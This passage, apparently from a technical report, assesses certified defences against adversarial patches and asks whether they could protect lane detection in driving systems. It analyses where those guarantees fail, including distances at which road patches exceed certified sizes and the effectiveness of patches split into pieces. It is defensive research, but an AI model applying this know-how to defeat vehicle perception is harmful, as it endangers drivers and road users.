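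With columns, T is 2, because a patch as wide as a column can overlap two neighbouring columns but not a third. Five versions are therefore enough.

An attacker can move T votes from the winning label to the runner-up, so the winner needs a lead of more than 2T votes on the clean image. With exactly 2T + 1 versions, that means the vote has to be unanimous. More versions would allow some disagreement, but each would show less of the image, because every column is visible in only one version.

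### Why detection needs only one mask over the patch

For detection, at least one mask must hide the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The method compares the ordinary segmentation with all the masked versions and raises an alert at every pixel where any of them differ.

If a pixel raises no alert in the clean image, its label in the segmentation matches its label in every masked version. After an attacker adds a patch, one masked version hides the patch completely. That version is the same for the clean and attacked images, so it gives the pixel the same label in both. The attacked segmentation therefore either keeps the pixel's original label or disagrees with that version and triggers an alert. If every mask left part of the patch visible, the attacker could influence all the versions and perhaps make them agree on a wrong label.

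Making the masks wider than the patch reduces the number needed. If the patch is p pixels wide and each column is m pixels wide, the columns can start m − p + 1 pixels apart, because a patch that sticks out of one column by a single pixel then starts where the next column does. On the model crop, 20 columns of 59 pixels would cover every position of a patch 36 pixels wide, the width of a 1% square. Each masked version would hide 12% of the image, compared with 80% for recovery.

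### Scores on everyday scenes

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 labels. The table gives results for its 2,000 validation images with BEiT-B, a segmentation network that was close to the best at the time.

| Guarantee | Patch size | What the masks show or hide | Pixels certified and correct | mIoU of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
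| None | – | – | – | 53 |
| Detection | 1% | Hide one column | 64% | 53 |
| Detection | 1% | Hide one row | 58% | 53 |
| Recovery | 0.5% | Show every fifth column | 46% | 25 |
| Recovery | 0.5% | Show every fifth row | 32% | 16 |
| Recovery | 0.5% | Show blocks, 7 versions (T = 3) | 39% | 20 |
| Recovery | 0.5% | Show blocks, 9 versions (T = 4) | 34% | 19 |

The last column gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), a measure of segmentation quality, in percent for images without a patch. For each label, intersection over union is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The mIoU is the mean over all labels. Detection leaves it at 53 because it does not change the output. Recovery replaces the output with a vote among predictions for heavily masked versions of the image, which cuts the mIoU by more than half even without an attack.

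Detection also produces false alerts. On a clean image, about 20% of pixels have the correct label but still raise an alert. The paper defines this figure as a share of the correctly labelled pixels. However, the certified share and the false-alert share add up to 83.6% for both columns and rows, which makes sense only if both are shares of all pixels. On that reading, the check raises an alert on 24% of the correctly labelled pixels. A car would also need a rule for turning scattered pixel alerts into a warning to the driver.

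Columns probably work best because most of the photographs have a clear horizon. A vertical strip therefore includes part of most large background areas, while a horizontal strip may show only sky or only ground.

On COCO-Stuff-10K, a second collection of everyday scenes, the method used an older network and certified 47% of pixels for detection and 30% for recovery at the same patch sizes.

### Why the averages say little about lane lines

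The share of certified pixels depends mainly on large surfaces. Yatsura and colleagues also calculated how much of each label's true area is certified and correct, then averaged across labels so that rare and small things count as much as walls. By this measure, the method certifies 33% for detection and 13% for recovery. For labels that fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, the figures are 57% and 41%.

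Lane lines would count as small objects. Two solid lines 10 centimetres wide, on either side of a 3.6-metre lane, fill about 1.9% of the model crop. A defence could therefore certify 98% of the pixels without certifying any part of a lane line. The paper gives road as an example of a large label but omits it from both lists of large labels, so even the higher figures do not include the road surface.

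A defence can also certify a high share of pixels when its output is useless. For comparison, Yatsura and colleagues adapted an older defence that shows the network one narrow column of the image at a time. It labelled most images almost entirely as wall and had an mIoU of 0.4, but 28% of its pixels still counted as certified and correct because walls are common in ADE20K.

A patch can cover a small object completely, leaving a defence nothing from which to recover it. A lane line is too long for a small patch to hide entirely, but a patch can easily hide the stretch nearest the car.

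### How the scores change with patch size

Yatsura and colleagues varied the patch size on 200 ADE20K images. Detection scores stayed high for patches up to 5% of the image. Recovery scores fell slowly as the patch grew to 2%. The paper warns that recovery against large patches may be too poor for systems that use the segmentation, unless robustness matters more than normal performance.

The masks explain much of this difference. On the model crop, a square patch covering 5% of the image is 81 pixels wide. Twenty detection columns would have to widen from 59 to 102 pixels to cover it, so each would hide 20% of the image instead of 12%.

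Each recovery version still shows about a fifth of the image, but in fewer and wider pieces. The inpainting network has to predict what lies in the hidden gaps between visible columns, which are about 100 pixels wide for a 0.5% patch and about 200 pixels wide for a 2% patch.

This type of recovery also has a hard limit. If the patch is 128 pixels wide, a quarter of the crop's width, the image has only four columns to share among five versions, so one version shows nothing. A square patch of that width fills 12.5% of the crop. Narrower columns would raise the limit, but a patch would then touch more of them, so the method would need more versions, and each would show less.

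### When the frame already contains the patch

All these scores come from clean images, but a recovery guarantee can still help with an attacked frame. If the frame differs from the clean scene by one patch, the clean scene also differs from the frame by one patch, so the guarantee for the frame covers the clean scene too. When all versions of the frame agree on a pixel, the vote there must therefore be the same as for the clean scene.

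Detection does not offer this assurance because its proof assumes that the clean image raised no alert at that pixel, and a car that has only the attacked frame cannot check this.

It is harder to determine how often the recovery guarantee would hold for attacked frames. To find a lower limit, Yatsura and colleagues certified clean images against two patches at once: one already placed by the attacker and one that the proof has to allow for. The method needs 2NT + 1 versions of the image for N patches, so two patches require nine versions with columns, where T = 2. For patches of only 0.1% of the image, it certified 42% of ADE20K pixels, with an mIoU of 20. On the model crop, 0.1% is a square of about 11 by 11 pixels.

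Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert, their defence for image classifiers, with real attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. MRCert could certify 35% of the images in which a 16 by 16 pixel patch had fooled the undefended network, and 25% of those in which a 32 by 32 pixel patch had. These patches cover 0.5% and 2% of the 224 by 224 pixel input.

The share of clean images that MRCert can guarantee to certify after any attack falls from 39% at the smaller patch size to 16% at the larger. Two older methods in the same comparison could not certify any images against two 48-by-48-pixel patches, each covering 4.6% of the image.

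### Segmentation certificates since then

Later work certifies segmentation of driving images faster, but against a different kind of attack. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. It builds networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input. This makes it possible to certify a 1024 by 1024 pixel image in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than methods that rely on many random samples.

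The guarantee holds only for changes up to a certain total strength, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. It suits faint noise spread over a whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white in all three colour channels has a strength of 1.7, and doing the same to a patch covering 1% of the model crop has a strength of 63. A certificate for faint noise therefore offers little protection against patches.

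Massena and colleagues say that researchers in this field have paid less attention to segmentation than to classification. Zhou and colleagues still cite Demasked Smoothing for segmentation in their review of patch certificates, so the method's scores from 2022 and 2023 seem to remain the reference point for patches. Nobody appears to have repeated the tests on driving or lane images.

### Certified image classifiers

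Classifiers have an easier task because they give one label to the whole image. PatchCleanser, the best-known certified recovery method for them, uses a set of square masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch. It first applies each mask alone. If the labels differ, it adds a second mask to the masked images whose labels differ from the majority. It accepts a minority label only if that label stays the same under every second mask. Otherwise it keeps the majority label.

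An image is certified if the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks hides it, and the image with that mask keeps the correct label whichever second mask is added. Any masked image that gets a wrong label must still show part of the patch. Adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test of staying the same under every second mask.

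*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser, with its best network on ImageNet, classifies 83.9% of clean images correctly and certifies 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *CertMask* gives certified scores of 66.4% for a 1% patch and 59.0% for a 3% patch. In the same comparison, four earlier methods certified between 7% and 26% of images at 2%. Certified defences for classifiers have improved rapidly, but mostly at the same small patch sizes.

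The next table compares PatchCleanser with later methods on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, where a 2% patch measures 32 by 32. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. HiCert is the detection method from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The basic method it is compared with raises an alert whenever any masked version of an image gets a different label from the whole image. The methods use different networks, so small differences between their results mean little.

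| Method | Guarantee | Correct on clean images | Certified at 2% | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% | – |
| PatchCURE | Recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| MRCert | Recovery | 81.3% | 39.5% | – |
| Basic masking check | Detection | 82.5% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert | Detection | 82.5% | 82.0% | 48.6% |

HiCert certifies nearly every image that its network recognises, but it raises many false alerts. In addition to the basic check, it raises an alert if the network has low confidence in any masked version of an image. This catches cases that the basic check misses, but it also flags almost half of the correctly recognised clean images. If the same rates held for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second, the basic check would flag about three harmless frames every second and HiCert about ten. At its strictest setting, HiCert raises a false alert on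 83% of correctly recognised clean images and certifies only 0.4 percentage points more.

*CertMask* reports a recovery score of 75.5% for a 2% patch, well above PatchCleanser's, from a single round of masking. That score needs caution because the proofs show that enough masks hide every possible patch, but not that the rule for combining the labels always recovers the right one. In the main experiments, six masks hide each possible patch, and if the masked images get different labels, the rule returns a label that exactly six of them get. An attacker could try to make exactly six other masked images get the same wrong label and leave the rest correct. The rule would then return the wrong label. One round in which all the masked images get the same label is enough to prove detection, so it seems safer to compare CertMask's scores with those of detection methods.

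### Why these guarantees do not carry over to lanes

A classifier needs only enough of the image to label it, so a defence can mask a region and run the classifier again. A lane-detection network must also locate the line inside the masked region. Similarly, Yatsura and colleagues say it is unclear how PatchCleanser could extend to segmentation, because every pixel needs a label, including those under the mask.

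The guarantee is also too coarse, because it covers the image's label but not the positions of the lane lines. A dirty road patch attack on a highway counted as successful if it caused a sideways shift of 0.735 metres. At a distance of 10 metres, an error of that size moves a lane line by 67 pixels in the model crop, yet "highway" would still be the correct label for the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to classifiers that give an image several labels at once, but the labels it guarantees still don't include positions.

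Certified object detectors come closer, because they report where things are. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gave the first provable defence against patches that make a detector miss an object. Its tests included KITTI, a collection of driving images. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) masks the image without using information about the patch's shape, size or position. A separate procedure then determines which objects the method can detect no matter what the patch contains.

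A guarantee against missed objects would not stop the sticker attacks, which add a false lane line. Object detectors also usually mark an object with a box, which describes a lane line poorly. The smallest upright box around the visible part of one line of a 3.6-metre lane fills about a third of the model crop, while the line itself fills less than 1%. Many different lines, including curved ones, would fit in the same box.

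Uncertified defences can outperform certified ones against known attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared nine uncertified and two certified defences under one attack, with one to three patches. The best uncertified defences scored higher than the certified ones, with an average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) above 80%, but this does not make them safer against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The paper also found that the computation ObjectSeeker needs rises exponentially with the number of patches.

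### Why larger patches cost more

A mask must be at least as large as the patch it hides. In practice it is larger, because a limited number of masks must cover every possible patch position. A larger mask is more likely to hide parts of the image required for a correct prediction.

Certified defences can perform very poorly on traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches that covered 2.4% of the image. The undefended networks recognised 98 to 99% of clean signs, but the defence certified only 1.7 to 4.8%. For one network, a mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while a mask over the centre caused 50 to 59% because it hid the symbol or number. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

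When Saxena and colleagues trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, the certified share rose sharply, to between 54 and 60%. The networks presumably learned to use whatever parts of the sign remained visible. A lane-detection network might benefit in the same way, since a line continues beyond the mask and the other side of the lane gives a further clue. Nobody seems to have tested this with a certified defence.

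*CertMask* used ImageNet to measure how mask size affects certification. With one network, the share of images certified fell from 68.5% with masks of 56 by 56 pixels to 54.3% with masks of 120 by 120, which hide 29% of the image. In another test, the share certified by PatchCleanser dropped to nearly zero as the patch grew to 130 by 130 pixels, a third of the image.

Smaller masks hide less, but more of them are needed. Along one side of an image L pixels long, masks of m pixels can hide every position of a patch of p pixels if their number is at least

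(L − p + 1) / (m − p + 1)

rounded up to a whole number. As the patch grows towards the size of the mask, the denominator shrinks and the number of masks rises steeply. PatchCleanser tests pairs of masks, so n masks require n(n + 1)/2 runs of the network to certify one image, including one run for each mask alone.

The table applies this to square patches on the model crop. In the third column, the number of masks stays at 36, in six rows of six, and the masks grow. In the last two columns, every mask stays at 100 by 100 pixels.

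| Patch, share of the crop | Side of the patch, pixels | Share of the crop under two of 36 masks | Masks of 100 by 100 pixels needed | Network runs per frame with those masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 | 13% | 32 | 528 |
| 2% | 51 | 16% | 50 | 1,275 |
| 5% | 81 | 26% | 198 | 19,701 |

A designer can therefore accept larger hidden areas or more computation. Even with 36 masks, certifying a frame takes 666 network runs, or 13,320 runs a second at 20 frames a second. If each frame doesn't have to be certified, PatchCleanser needs only 36 runs when all the single-mask labels for a frame agree.

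Demasked Smoothing needs far fewer runs. Recovery with columns takes five, and detection can use about twenty. Each run includes inpainting, which takes roughly as much computation as the segmentation. On five graphics processors, Yatsura and colleagues certified the 2,000 ADE20K images in about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or 2.2 and 3.6 seconds per image. OpenPilot processes a frame every 0.05 seconds. Smaller images and newer hardware would narrow this gap. The runs do not depend on each other, so with enough processors they could happen in parallel, and each frame would take little longer than one inpainting and one segmentation.

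## At what distance does a road marking shrink to a certified area?

The 5.4 by 36 metre dirty road patch fills 1% of the reference camera's full frame at 16 metres, and 1% of the model crop at 39 metres. At shorter distances it is too large for a 1% certificate to cover. At highway speed, a car gets from 39 metres to 7 metres, where the published drives began, in 1.1 seconds. In that time the network processes 22 frames to which a 1% certificate would not apply.

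### Solving the area formula for distance

For a level camera on a flat road, the patch's area in pixels at distance Z is

A = ½ · w · h · f² · (1/Z² − 1/(Z + 36)²)

With a width of 5.4 metres and the reference camera's height and focal length, the factor multiplying the bracket is about 2.73 million.

One percent of the model crop is 1,311 pixels, so the bracket must equal 1,311 divided by 2.73 million, or 0.00048. Z appears twice in the bracket, so there is no short formula for it, but repeated substitution soon gives the answer. Leaving out the second term gives Z = 45.6 metres, the distance for a patch that runs to the horizon. Putting 45.6 into the second term and solving for the Z in the first gives 39.8 metres. Two more rounds give 39.1 and 39.0, and further rounds change the result by only a few centimetres.

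The table gives the calculated distances for four certified sizes. The times and frame counts are for a car driving from each distance to the 7-metre mark at 29 m/s (about 105 km/h), with its camera recording 20 frames a second.

| Certified size | Distance, full frame | Time to 7 m | Frames | Distance, model crop | Time to 7 m | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 m | 0.01 s | 0 | 19.1 m | 0.42 s | 8 |
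| 2% | 11.2 m | 0.15 s | 3 | 28.9 m | 0.75 s | 15 |
| 1% | 15.6 m | 0.30 s | 6 | 39.0 m | 1.10 s | 22 |
| 0.5% | 21.5 m | 0.50 s | 10 | 52.0 m | 1.55 s | 31 |

Doubling the certified size shortens the distance by only about a quarter, because the patch grows quickly in the image as the car approaches. At 20 m/s, the local-road speed in the simulator test, all the times are 45% longer, and the car takes 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames, to go from 39 to 7 metres away.

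The patch also remains too large after the 7-metre mark. If the car drives straight over it, the patch fills more than 1% of the crop until its far edge has almost reached the bottom of the image. In total, the patch exceeds 1% of the crop for 70 metres of driving, or 2.4 seconds at highway speed.

### Comparison with the published attack

A certificate for patches up to 5% of the full frame covers the published attack's patch only when it is at least 7.2 metres away. The drives in the main experiment began only 20 centimetres closer, at 7 metres, so the patch was too large for the certificate in every frame.

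The certificate would therefore stop applying almost exactly where the attack was shown to work. At 29 m/s, the patch is 5.6 metres away one frame after the start and fills 8.6% of the full frame. Its share of the frame peaks at about 35% when the near edge of the patch reaches the bottom of the frame, unless the bonnet blocks the view. An average successful attack lasted 0.9 seconds, or 18 frames, and the patch filled more than 5% of the full frame in all 18.

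The full-frame distances apply to a network that receives the whole camera image, as Tesla's lane network did in 2018. A newer example is *BADAS-3.0* (2026), a single-camera driving model that shrinks a whole widescreen image to 256 by 256 pixels. The dashcam in its training data has a wider view than the reference camera, with a focal length of 0.60 times the frame width compared with 0.78. If the dashcam were mounted at the reference camera's height, the patch would fill 4.2% of the model's input at 7 metres and more than 5% at distances below 6.4 metres.

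OpenPilot's network receives only the crop, so the longer distances apply to the system that Sato and colleagues attacked. A 5% certificate then stops covering the marking at 19 metres, eight frames before the published drives began. Cropping is common elsewhere too. Sato and Chen kept only the central part of each frame when they tested other lane-detection networks on the same recordings, so that the lane took up as much of the image width as in the networks' training data.

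The percentage of the full frame that a patch fills can be misleading for OpenPilot. In the test with a printed patch, 27 of the 45 camera positions were 7, 8 or 9 metres away. At those positions the patch filled less than 5% of the full frame, yet it misled the steering as strongly as it did from closer.

Only the simulator test included distances at which a certificate covering patches up to 1% of the crop would apply. The test's 70-metre patch exceeds 1% of the crop once the car is within 42 metres. A car that started 100 metres away at highway speed therefore drove for two seconds before the patch reached that size. The test does not show whether the patch had any effect during that time.

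Some tests of image classifiers use much larger patches. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* varies the patch from 16 to 112 pixels on each side, and the largest covers a quarter of the image. The dirty road patch shrinks to a quarter of the model crop at 8.9 metres. Even a lane-detection certificate for patches that large would stop applying before the car reached the attack's starting position.

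### Which assumption moves the distances most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Except in the last row, the percentages refer to the model input.

| Change from the reference case | Distance at 5% | Distance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 m | 39.0 m |
| Patch 12 m long | 16.6 m | 31.5 m |
| Patch 70 m long | 19.9 m | 42.3 m |
| Patch 3.6 m wide | 15.9 m | 32.8 m |
| Camera 1.6 m above the road | 21.7 m | 43.7 m |
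| Camera 2.44 m above the road | 26.2 m | 52.0 m |
| Wide model input, focal length 455 pixels | 10.0 m | 21.2 m |
| Patch starts at the foot of a 2° rise | 24.3 m | 58.6 m |
| Patch starts just beyond a 2° crest | 14.8 m | 23.7 m |
| Percentage of the full frame | 7.2 m | 15.6 m |

Using the full frame instead of a crop shortens the 1% distance by 60%, more than any other change in the table. Only the full-frame row has a 5% distance close to 7 metres.

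A 10% increase in focal length, with the image size unchanged, increases the 1% distance for the crop by 3.3 metres. A 10% increase in camera height adds 1.6 metres, and a 10% longer patch adds about half a metre.

Cropping and focal length have such large effects because both change how much of the scene fits in the image. Resolution alone doesn't affect the percentages, so focal length matters only relative to the image size. In the reference camera, the focal length is 0.78 times the width of the full frame and 1.78 times the width of the crop, so the crop shows what a camera with a much longer lens would see.

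*BADAS-3.0* lists front cameras from several driving datasets, with focal lengths from 0.48 to 1.15 times the frame width. If the reference camera's full frame kept its shape and its focal length varied over this range, the 1% distance would vary from 9.8 to 22.3 metres, still well short of the 39 metres for the crop.

The front camera in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from self-driving cars, is near the upper end. According to *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the camera's images measure 1920 by 1280 pixels and show 25.2 degrees to either side. Dividing half the image width by the tangent of that angle gives a focal length of 2,040 pixels, or 1.06 times the width. If this camera were mounted at the same height as the reference camera, the patch would fill 5% of its image at 10.3 metres and 1% at 21.9 metres. Waymo cropped and shrank the images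 before publishing them, so a dataset's full frame may be only part of what the camera recorded.

A change of slope can matter more than camera height. A patch that starts at the foot of a 2° rise exceeds 1% of the crop from almost 20 metres farther away than on a flat road. Tilting the camera 3° up or down changes the 39-metre distance only slightly, by less than 20 centimetres. Counting every pixel the patch touches, as a strict certificate must, increases it to about 41 metres.

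A carmaker knows its own camera and network input, so it can calculate these distances far more precisely than the table as a whole suggests, but it does not know the size of the attacker's patch or the shape of the road. A defence against patches of any length would have to assume a patch that runs to the horizon, which reaches 1% of the crop at 45.6 metres.

### Markings that fit at every distance

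The stickers that misled a Tesla stay within the smallest certified size in the table in every frame, whatever their distance from the car. The single sticker that Jing and colleagues tested, 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long, fills at most about 0.05% of the model crop, even at the bottom edge. A square sticker 20 centimetres on each side fills at most 0.2%, which is also within that size.

The stickers Tencent Keen Security Lab laid at an intersection probably fit too, since Sato and colleagues put their length at less than 5 metres. Even a solid line 5 metres long and 10 centimetres wide would fill only 0.5% of the crop at 7 metres and 1.0% at the bottom edge.

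The 36-metre white line that misled OpenPilot in about half of the scenarios fills less than 1% of the crop until the car is 6.1 metres away, and it never fills more than 1.3%. A defence certified against patches of up to 2% of the crop could therefore cover the line in every frame, but it would not cover the dirty road patch once the car is within 29 metres.

Bright strips of sunlight are a less clear case because the attacker makes them by casting a shadow with gaps in it. The shadow also changes the pixels around the strips, so a certificate would have to cover the whole shaded area. The two strips in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* that led a real car into cardboard barriers would together fill 1% of the crop at 9.7 metres and at most 3.5%, not counting the shadow.

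### Why fitting is not enough

Comparing areas alone can make a marking seem to fit when its shape does not. Most certificates assume a square, or for *CertMask* a rectangle of known width and height, and a road patch's footprint is much wider than a square of the same area.

A marking that fits within the certified area may still change the detected lane, because the method of Yatsura and colleagues leaves more than a third of pixels without a certified correct label for detection, and more than half for recovery.

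Better components have so far made little difference. With a larger version of the same segmentation network, the certified share rose from 64% to 65% for detection and from 46% to 48% for recovery. Replacing the network that fills in the hidden areas with another strong one changed both figures by less than one percentage point. A weaker one cut the certified share for recovery from 47% to 32% on a smaller set of images.

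Lane lines are especially difficult because they are thin. A 10-centimetre line is 2.3 pixels wide in the crop at 39 metres and 1.2 pixels wide at 75 metres, the patch's far edge. An error of a pixel or two in the filled-in image could shift the line by its own width or remove it.

A patch that starts 39 metres away covers only 14 of the 208 pixel rows below the horizon, and the lane lines between it and the car stay visible. A defence that hid only this patch would therefore lose little of the lane. But the proof has to hold for every possible patch position, including those over the nearest and most useful part of a line, which is harder than defending against the real patch at that distance.

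In the traffic-sign tests by Saxena and colleagues, every patch was within the certified size, but PatchCleanser certified none of the speed-limit signs when it used normally trained networks. The dirty road patch fills the same share of the crop, 2.4%, at 27 metres.

The certified shares also come from clean images. For frames that already contain a patch, Yatsura and colleagues estimated the certified share only for patches covering 0.1% of the image. The dirty road patch shrinks to 0.1% of the crop at 98 metres, where it is only three pixel rows high. A car at highway speed reaches the 7-metre mark about three seconds later.

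## Do shape and number of pieces matter as well as area?

Most certificates apply only to a patch that fits inside one upright rectangle of a stated height and width. At 7 metres, the 36-metre dirty road patch fills 5.3% of the reference camera's full frame, but the smallest upright rectangle around it fills 9.2%. For a thin line to one side of the camera, the rectangle can be more than 20 times the area of the line. An attack in several pieces can fall outside a certificate even if each piece would fit inside the rectangle on its own.

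### The enclosing rectangle

Masking defences hide parts of the image behind rectangles whose edges follow the pixel rows and columns. To hide a trapezoid completely, a mask must be at least as large as the trapezoid's enclosing rectangle.

If a marking lies across the line straight ahead of the camera, its near edge is its widest part in the image, so a rectangle covering the marking must be at least as wide as that edge. For the dirty road patch at 7 metres, the rectangle is about 702 by 133 pixels. The crop is only 512 pixels wide, so the part of the rectangle inside it measures 512 by 133 pixels and fills 52% of the crop, compared with 38% for the patch's footprint.

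For such a marking, the rectangle is 2 / (1 + Z1/Z2) times as large as the footprint, where Z1 and Z2 are the distances to the near and far edges. The factor is 1.7 for the patch at 7 metres and 1.3 at 50 metres, and it never exceeds 2.

A marking that lies entirely to one side has no such limit. In the image, it slants towards the point where the lane lines converge, so its near and far ends occupy different columns. If its sides are X1 and X2 metres from the line straight ahead, with X1 the smaller, its enclosing rectangle is f · (X2/Z1 − X1/Z2) pixels wide.

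The single sticker from the Tesla road test fills 12 pixels when it is 10 metres ahead and two metres to the side. Its enclosing rectangle measures 25 by 14 pixels, which is still only 0.27% of the crop.

The 36-metre white line that misled OpenPilot in about half of the scenarios fits within a 2% certificate by area in every frame. But if it runs along the lane 1.5 metres to the side of the camera, its enclosing rectangle at 7 metres measures 171 by 133 pixels. That is 17% of the crop and about 23 times the line's own area, so a 2% certificate for upright rectangles would not cover it.

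### Flat footprints and square patches

For a marking straight ahead, the enclosing rectangle is w · Z2 / (h · L) times as wide as it is high, where L is the marking's length on the road. The focal length cancels out, so for a given marking the proportions depend only on the camera's height and distance. The dirty road patch's rectangle is 5.3 times as wide as it is high at 7 metres, 8.1 times at 30 metres and 10.6 times at 50 metres.

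Most published tests use square patches, although Yatsura and colleagues define a patch by its height and width and report their results by its share of the image. A square certificate is poorly suited to a patch that looks wide and short in the image, because the square has to be as wide as the patch. The table gives the calculated distances at which the 36-metre patch becomes larger than each certified size in the model crop as the car approaches.

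| Certified size | By footprint area | By area of the enclosing rectangle | By fit inside a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 m | 23 m | 61 m |
| 2% | 29 m | 33 m | 96 m |
| 1% | 39 m | 43 m | 136 m |
| 0.5% | 52 m | 57 m | 192 m |

Using the enclosing rectangle adds only about 4 or 5 metres to each distance, but using the square more than triples every distance. At 136 metres, where the patch becomes too wide for a 1% square, the patch is less than two pixel rows high.

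A defence designed for flat rectangles would avoid most of this loss. At 39 metres the patch measures about 126 by 14 pixels. If PatchCleanser used 36 masks sized for that rectangle, any two of them would hide at most 16% of the crop, compared with up to 43% for masks sized for a square 126 pixels wide.

*PatchGuard* (2020), which introduced an earlier certified classifier, supports this. The classifier's certified accuracy depended largely on the number of pixels in the patch, and rectangles reduced it no more than squares did. However, the defence has to know the patch's shape in advance, and a road marking's shape in the image changes with distance.

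### Column masks and row masks

Column masks in Demasked Smoothing run from the top to the bottom of the image, so the guarantee covers a patch of any height if it is no wider than the stated limit. With row masks, the guarantee covers a patch of any width if it is no taller than the stated limit.

Column masks are poorly suited to the dirty road patch. At 7 metres, the patch spans 60% of the full frame's width and the entire width of the crop, so a column mask would have to cover the whole crop to hide it.

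Recovery needs at least five columns, so the patch must be narrower than a quarter of the image. As the car approaches, the patch exceeds that width at 17 metres in the full frame and at 38 metres in the crop.

The next table compares these limits with those for row masks. It also gives the distance at which the patch's image has 20 columns or rows, so that each of the five masked versions shows four of them.

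| Image | Five columns | 20 columns | Five rows | 20 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | 17 m | 84 m | 4.5 m | 17 m |
| Model crop | 38 m | 192 m | 13 m | 41 m |

Row masks work at much shorter distances because the dirty road patch's footprint is so flat. A row-mask certificate for a square covering 0.5% of the crop allows a patch 26 rows high, so it would cover the dirty road patch down to about 25 metres. The footprint fills 2.7% of the crop at that distance, so in this case comparing areas makes the certificate seem weaker than it is.

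However, row masks certified fewer pixels than column masks with every network that Yatsura and colleagues tested, by 4 to 6 percentage points for detection and 10 to 17 points for recovery. The gap was wider for labels that usually fill a large part of the image. With the main network on ADE20K, recovery certified 41% of the area of such labels with column masks and 17% with row masks.

Row masks may work better for lane detection than these scores suggest. On a straight road, nearly every band of rows below the horizon shows a piece of both lane lines, so the inpainting network would often only have to join the pieces above and below the masked band. Bands near the horizon are harder to fill in, because the 26 rows just below it contain all the road beyond 43 metres. Nobody appears to have tested this on lane images.

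Masks built from blocks as high and wide as the patch scored between column masks and row masks. At 30 metres, the dirty road patch measures 164 by 20 pixels, so the crop has only four columns of that width, too few for column masks. The crop has 52 blocks, and each of seven masked versions would show seven or eight of them.

### A dirty road patch in eight pieces

Sato and colleagues also divided the 5.4 by 36 metre area into 15 rectangles, three across and five along the road, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres. They then simulated attacks that used only some of these pieces and left the rest of the road bare.

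| Number of pieces | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (whole patch) | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

Eight pieces were almost as effective as the whole patch, but took about 0.4 seconds longer to work. With six pieces, the average time was still well below the 2.5 seconds a driver needs to react.

When the car is 7 metres from the grid, one piece straight ahead of the camera fills about 14,000 pixels, which is 1.4% of the full frame and 11% of the crop. A piece in the farthest row fills only about 220 pixels. Eight pieces can therefore fill from 3,600 to 51,500 pixels of the full frame, depending on their positions. The largest value is 95% of the whole patch's footprint.

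A certificate for one patch the size of a single piece doesn't cover this attack, which spreads eight pieces over the road. Every mask of that size leaves some of the pieces visible, so none of the masked images used in certified detection is free of the attack.

Recovery fails with even fewer pieces. With column masks, two pieces in different parts of the image can affect four of the five versions, which is enough to outvote the fifth.

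A defender can get around this by treating all the pieces as a single patch. *PatchGuard* calls this the most direct approach, but warns that the combined region becomes too large when the pieces are far apart. The rectangle around eight pieces of the dirty road patch can be as large as the one around the whole patch, so the attacker may use about half as much material without making the defender's task any easier.

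A defence can also allow for eight separate patches, but doing so is much more demanding. Under Yatsura and colleagues' rule for several patches, recovery with column masks would need 33 versions of the image, each showing about 3% of it. Each piece would have to be less than 16 pixels wide in the crop, which is true only beyond 102 metres.

PatchCleanser handles K patches by applying K masks at once, and certifies an image by checking every combination of 2K masks. With 36 masks to choose from, certifying against four patches means checking 30 million combinations of eight masks, and certifying against eight patches means checking 7 billion combinations of 16. Sixteen masks would also hide a large part of the image.

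Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that scattered patches are harder to certify against. In their ethics statement, they suggest countering their own defence with such patches if someone uses it in weapons or for unauthorised surveillance.

### Three small stickers

Treating several pieces as one patch works better when they are small and close together. Suppose an attacker lays three square stickers, each 20 centimetres wide, evenly spaced in a line between 10 and 15 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the side. The stickers fill about 72 pixels in total, but the rectangle around all three measures 61 by 37 pixels, or about 2,250 pixels. This rectangle covers 0.2% of the full frame and 1.7% of the crop.

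A certificate for any rectangle with an area of up to 2% of the crop would cover all three, but a certificate for only a square of that area would not, because the square is just 51 pixels wide.

Column masks could treat the three stickers as one patch or as three separate patches, and treating them as one leaves much more of the lane visible in each masked version. One patch needs columns 61 pixels wide and five masked versions, each showing about a fifth of the image. Three patches need columns only 21 pixels wide but 13 versions, each showing about a thirteenth of the image.

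This advantage shrinks as the car approaches. When the nearest sticker is 7 metres away, the rectangle around all three measures 102 by 66 pixels and fills 5.1% of the crop.

The two stickers in the Tesla road test, including the gap between them, span 1.5 metres, the same length as the single sticker. The pair therefore has the same enclosing rectangle, so a certificate that covers the single sticker also covers the pair.

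### Certificates for unknown shapes and several patches

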